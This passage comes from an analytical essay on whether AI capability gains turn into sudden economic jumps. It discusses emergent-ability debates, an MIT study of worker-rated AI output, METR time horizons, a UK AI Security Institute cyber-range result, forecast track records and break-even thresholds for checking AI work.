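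It is unclear whether anyone can predict the jumps. Wei wrote that a smooth measure would be very significant if it could predict when an all-or-nothing score would rise, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said the abilities are "still unpredictable" because Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which measures will show a jump, or when. The law that Krajewski and colleagues later fitted predicts some benchmark scores, but Lourie and colleagues found that such trends often fail to hold.

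### Workers' ratings of AI output

Most of this dispute concerned arithmetic and exam questions. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, contrasts two ways AI could improve at ordinary work. In a "crashing wave", models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, and soon afterwards do the same for somewhat longer ones. In a "rising tide", success rates increase gradually for tasks of every length.

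The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's list of tasks in each occupation and kept those where they judged that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. They had a model write concrete examples of each task, like those a manager might give a worker, and had 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answer them. People with experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that a machine had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without further edits. The sample contained more than 60,000 ratings on 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

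Across all models, 60 per cent of the answers were good enough to use unedited, and 27 per cent were better than an average worker's. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. The fitted curve puts it at about 63 per cent on tasks that would take a person one hour, 57 per cent on ten-hour tasks and 50 per cent on hundred-hour tasks. Near the average success rate, making a task ten times as long lowered success by 6.6 percentage points.

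Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to results from METR's first time-horizon study and found a slope four times as steep as in the MIT data. The difference is even larger for a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose success rate on METR's tasks fell from 80 per cent to 50 per cent when tasks became about four times as long. At the slope in the MIT data, the same drop would require tasks more than 100,000 times as long. Mertens and colleagues calculated that errors in the workers' time estimates could explain their flatter curve only if those estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 5.5. They think a more likely reason is that METR's tasks have definite right answers and most office work doesn't.

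Improvement over time was also gradual. The best models succeeded on about 60 per cent of 1.5-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, and they improved at a similar pace on shorter and longer tasks. Failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Yet the same data imply that the length of tasks models can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is shorter than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. Success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer that a small rise in success greatly increases this length, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

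Newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every task length, but large models beat small ones mostly on short tasks. If that pattern holds generally, using more compute to make models bigger helps least on the long tasks where the optimists expect the most value, and the gains on those tasks come from other changes developers make between generations.

Still, gradual average improvement doesn't rule out thresholds. The study by Mertens and colleagues gave each example to only five of its 41 models, so it can't track a single task across successive generations to see whether success came suddenly. Its curves average thousands of tasks, so they could look smooth even if success on each task jumped sharply at a different time. Value can also jump when capability improves smoothly, because an employer who stops checking work at 97 per cent success will do so however quickly or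 slowly models reach that level. If the odds of success on 1.5-hour tasks kept growing at the study's pace, models would reach 97 per cent in about 2033. The study projects 88 to 97 per cent success by 2030 for tasks of all lengths.

The study probably makes long tasks look easier than they are. Each example had to fit in about 150 words and contain all the information needed, and models could write no more than 700 words in reply. Few tasks that take a person 25 hours produce only a page and a half of text, and a reader may accept a plausible answer to such a task without noticing that it is wrong. The study also excludes work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. Its newest models date from August 2025, so it does not cover the agents of 2026.

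### Tests that models suddenly passed

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a much more abrupt change in models' ability to break into the simulated company networks it builds without human help. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the hardest of these networks, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than its predecessors and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and another successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 11 times out of 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last run.

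The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of compute, but the conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off their safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. So the result doesn't show that the public version of the model could break into a real company.

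A change from no successes to nothing but successes could be a crashing wave, but all-or-nothing scoring could also produce it from a fairly small improvement. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent, and 12 failures would be compatible with one as high as about 22 per cent. If a break-in took 100 steps and every step had to succeed, raising the accuracy of each step from 98.5 to 99.75 per cent would raise the success rate from about 22 to 78 per cent. A record of how far GPT-5.6 Sol got before it failed would help to show whether the underlying skill also jumped. Either way, the difference between a partial and a complete break-in matters greatly to the network's owner.

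Historical ciphers are a similar case. AFP reported in October 2026 that people using general-purpose AI models had solved dozens of them. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told the agency that most of the list had been solved since mid-September. A half-solved cipher can be nearly as unreadable as an untouched one, so scoring is close to all-or-nothing. The ciphers also seem to have required much the same ability, which would explain why so many were solved at once. But the timing depends on when enthusiasts decided to try, and word of the first successes must have encouraged others. Earlier models may have been able to solve some of the ciphers.

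In both cases, outsiders see only finished models, so progress that was continuous over months of training reaches the public in steps. Neither case came with an economic gain of comparable size. An old letter may be very valuable to a historian, but solving the whole list would add almost nothing to economic output.

### From a jump in capability to a jump in value

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that sudden gains in capability lead to sudden changes in the economy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capability will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor took a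 similar view in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

Slow adoption can hide even a sharp threshold. Suppose 1,000 firms would each gain $1 million a year from an agent, and the agent becomes good enough for all of them on the same day. If a tenth of the remaining firms adopt it each year, their combined annual gain is $100 million after one year and about $410 million after five. It reaches half its final level of $1 billion after about six and a half years. By then, compute would have grown about 9,000-fold at the fourfold annual rate that Ord cites. A chart of value against compute would show steeply diminishing returns, even though the agent became good enough for every firm on the same day.

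The best reply is that some of the most valuable uses of AI don't require anyone to reorganise. A company that already pays for a coding agent can upgrade by choosing a new model from a menu. Anthropic's accounts suggest this matters a great deal, since existing customers were paying about nine times as much as a year earlier. New companies can organise themselves around agents from the start, and criminals who use AI to break into networks don't need regulatory approval. Agents can also do some of the adoption work, such as connecting old software to new.

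That reply is convincing for software, where tests often show quickly whether the work is right. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on easily verified work and on open-ended work. They cite their own trial, in which AI agents did open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If they are right, revenue from coding is a poor guide to how fast law firms or hospitals will respond to a better model. But coding revenue does disprove any general claim that organisations take many years to start spending heavily on AI.

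Organisational change can also create thresholds. A firm that must spend $5 million on reorganising before it can use agents will wait until the expected gain exceeds that amount, then reorganise all at once. Removing an obstacle can have the same effect without any change in the models. If regulators began to accept computer simulations in place of some clinical trials, the value of AI in drug discovery could rise sharply that year. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to look for reforms like this, and criticise people who treat naming a bottleneck as the end of the discussion. A regulator's schedule would be more useful than a capability index for predicting such a jump.

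### How forecasts have fared

Thresholds are harder to predict than to recognise afterwards, and some are hard to recognise even then. In *General capability*, Lewis writes that agents have changed software engineering so much that a few engineers told him they no longer write code by hand. But he finds this change "invisible in the time horizon curve", which stayed on its existing trend as Claude Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's coding agent came into wide use.

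He offers several explanations. Engineers may have used the early gains to make their work more pleasant instead of producing more. Coding with agents may feel more productive than it is. Or earlier models, perhaps Opus 4.1 or o3, may already have been good enough, and products and habits took time to catch up. If the last explanation is right, models crossed the most important threshold so far without anyone noticing, and nobody can now say with confidence which model crossed it.

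An earlier misjudgement involved Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Wei and colleagues recount that the researchers who built GPT-3 suspected its design or training objective and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later succeeded with about eight times the compute and no such change, so GPT-3's own builders had mistaken a threshold in scale for a limit of its design or training. The AI Security Institute also misjudged how long its Zero Energy test would last. It built the test after April 2026, when a model first beat the institute's earlier, weaker network. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

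Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 are more precise, but even with precise forecasts it can be hard to tell whether they have failed. On 14 January, she forecast the longest 50 per cent time horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, and she found it hard to believe that agents would still struggle with 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess was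 over 100 hours.

METR's November figure for public models was at most 27 hours, close to Cotra's January forecast and far below the February forecast that replaced it within weeks. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because METR had by then switched to a new and harder set of tasks, and agents might score higher on the kind Cotra had in mind.

| Forecast | Level named | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
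|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon of about 24 hours | End of 2026 | METR reports up to 27 hours |
| Cotra, February 2026 | 50% horizon above 100 hours | End of 2026 | Not reached on METR's new tasks |
| Cotra, January 2026 | AI research fully automated (10% chance) | End of 2026 | Has not happened |
| AI Security Institute | Zero Energy unbeaten "for a lot longer" | No date | Beaten within eight months of April |
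| Mertens and colleagues | 88–97% success on most text-based tasks | 2030 | Too early to judge |

One year without the event can't refute a 10 per cent forecast. The bigger problem is that every forecast in the table concerns what models can do, and none estimates how much customers will spend or save once models reach the stated level. Mertens and colleagues state that they measure capability, not adoption, and that they leave out the cost of putting a model to work.

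Cotra's February post suggests a possible economic threshold because, she argues, long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but a team can split a month's work and nearly always splits a year's. If most large projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, agents that can consistently do tasks of around 80 hours might be able to make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She expects this not to work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months, but she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

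This idea could be tested. If "consistently" means 80 per cent of the time and the hazard rate is constant, the threshold corresponds to a 50 per cent horizon of about 250 hours. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, public models would reach that in autumn 2027. If agents still needed people to keep large software projects coherent well after that, it would be evidence against the idea. Other suggested thresholds differ much more widely. Lewis notes that METR and others favour a horizon of one month, while one forecasting group extrapolates 80 per cent horizons to between 3 and 125 years. Going from one month to 125 years takes between 10 and 11 doublings, or a little over three years at METR's latest pace.

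### What it would take to name a threshold in advance

A useful prediction would begin with one task at one kind of employer, such as processing invoices at a company that uses an agent. If a check costs $3 and an uncaught error costs $300, then by the earlier break-even formula the company should stop checking once the agent is right more than 99 per cent of the time. Making the prediction also requires the agent's success rate on the company's own invoices, because a benchmark score may be far off. If that rate is 96 per cent, the error rate has to halve twice, from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, to reach the threshold.

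How soon the agent crosses the threshold depends on how fast its error rate on invoices falls. If the error rate falls as fast as METR's horizons grow, crossing will take about seven months. If it falls at the rate in the MIT study, crossing will take four and a half to five and a half years. A forecaster who hasn't measured progress on invoices specifically can't tell whether the agent will cross the threshold in 2027 or 2031.

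The cost of an error is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from $100 to $900, the acceptable error rate could range from 3 per cent down to 0.33 per cent. The possible dates for reaching that rate would then span almost a year at METR's pace and seven to nine years at the pace in the MIT study. The company can narrow the range cheaply by reviewing its past mistakes.

Finally, the forecaster has to say what will happen and when. For example, they might predict that the share of invoices that such companies pay without a human check will rise from under 5 per cent to over half within a year of the agent passing 99 per cent. Companies whose errors cost ten times as much should keep checking, so they can serve as a comparison group. If both groups stop checking at the same time, something else caused the change, perhaps a new rule from their auditors or a trend among managers. If neither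 stops, either the threshold was in the wrong place or the formula left out something that matters to them.

Even a successful prediction of this kind would cover only one task. To predict a bend in economy-wide gains, researchers would have to repeat the exercise for enough kinds of work to show whether the thresholds cluster at similar levels of capability. Employers and AI companies hold most of the data needed to do this.

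### Claims without a stated threshold

The usual argument for spending on AI is that value will rise steeply once models become good enough, but it doesn't specify how good or at what, so no result can count against it. If value stays flat, proponents can say that models haven't reached the threshold. They can take a rise as evidence that models have reached it, and a later plateau as a sign that another threshold lies ahead. Past data on value and compute can't settle the matter, because any such data would fit a curve that turns sharply upward just after the last data point.

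Evidence can weaken the claim that a threshold lies ahead if the claim gives even a rough range for where it is. An investor might give even odds that the economic value of AI will jump at one of the next five tenfold increases in compute, with each equally likely. After two increases with no jump, the probability that one is still coming within that range should fall from 50 per cent to 38. After four it should be 17, and after five, zero. If the investor instead moves the range forward after each increase, the probability will stay at 50 per cent.

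Sceptics make the same mistake if they predict that organisations will adopt AI slowly without giving a rate. Almost any outcome fits that prediction, because its defenders can say that fast growth is confined to software and count slow growth as confirmation. Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure particular benefits and harms and to study disruption in labour markets, which could supply such rates.

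Misjudging where a threshold lies is more expensive for those paying to reach it. If each attempt uses ten times the compute of the last, and the price of compute stays the same, the next attempt costs about nine times as much as all the earlier ones combined. A developer that has been wrong four times has therefore spent only about a tenth of the total cost of five attempts.
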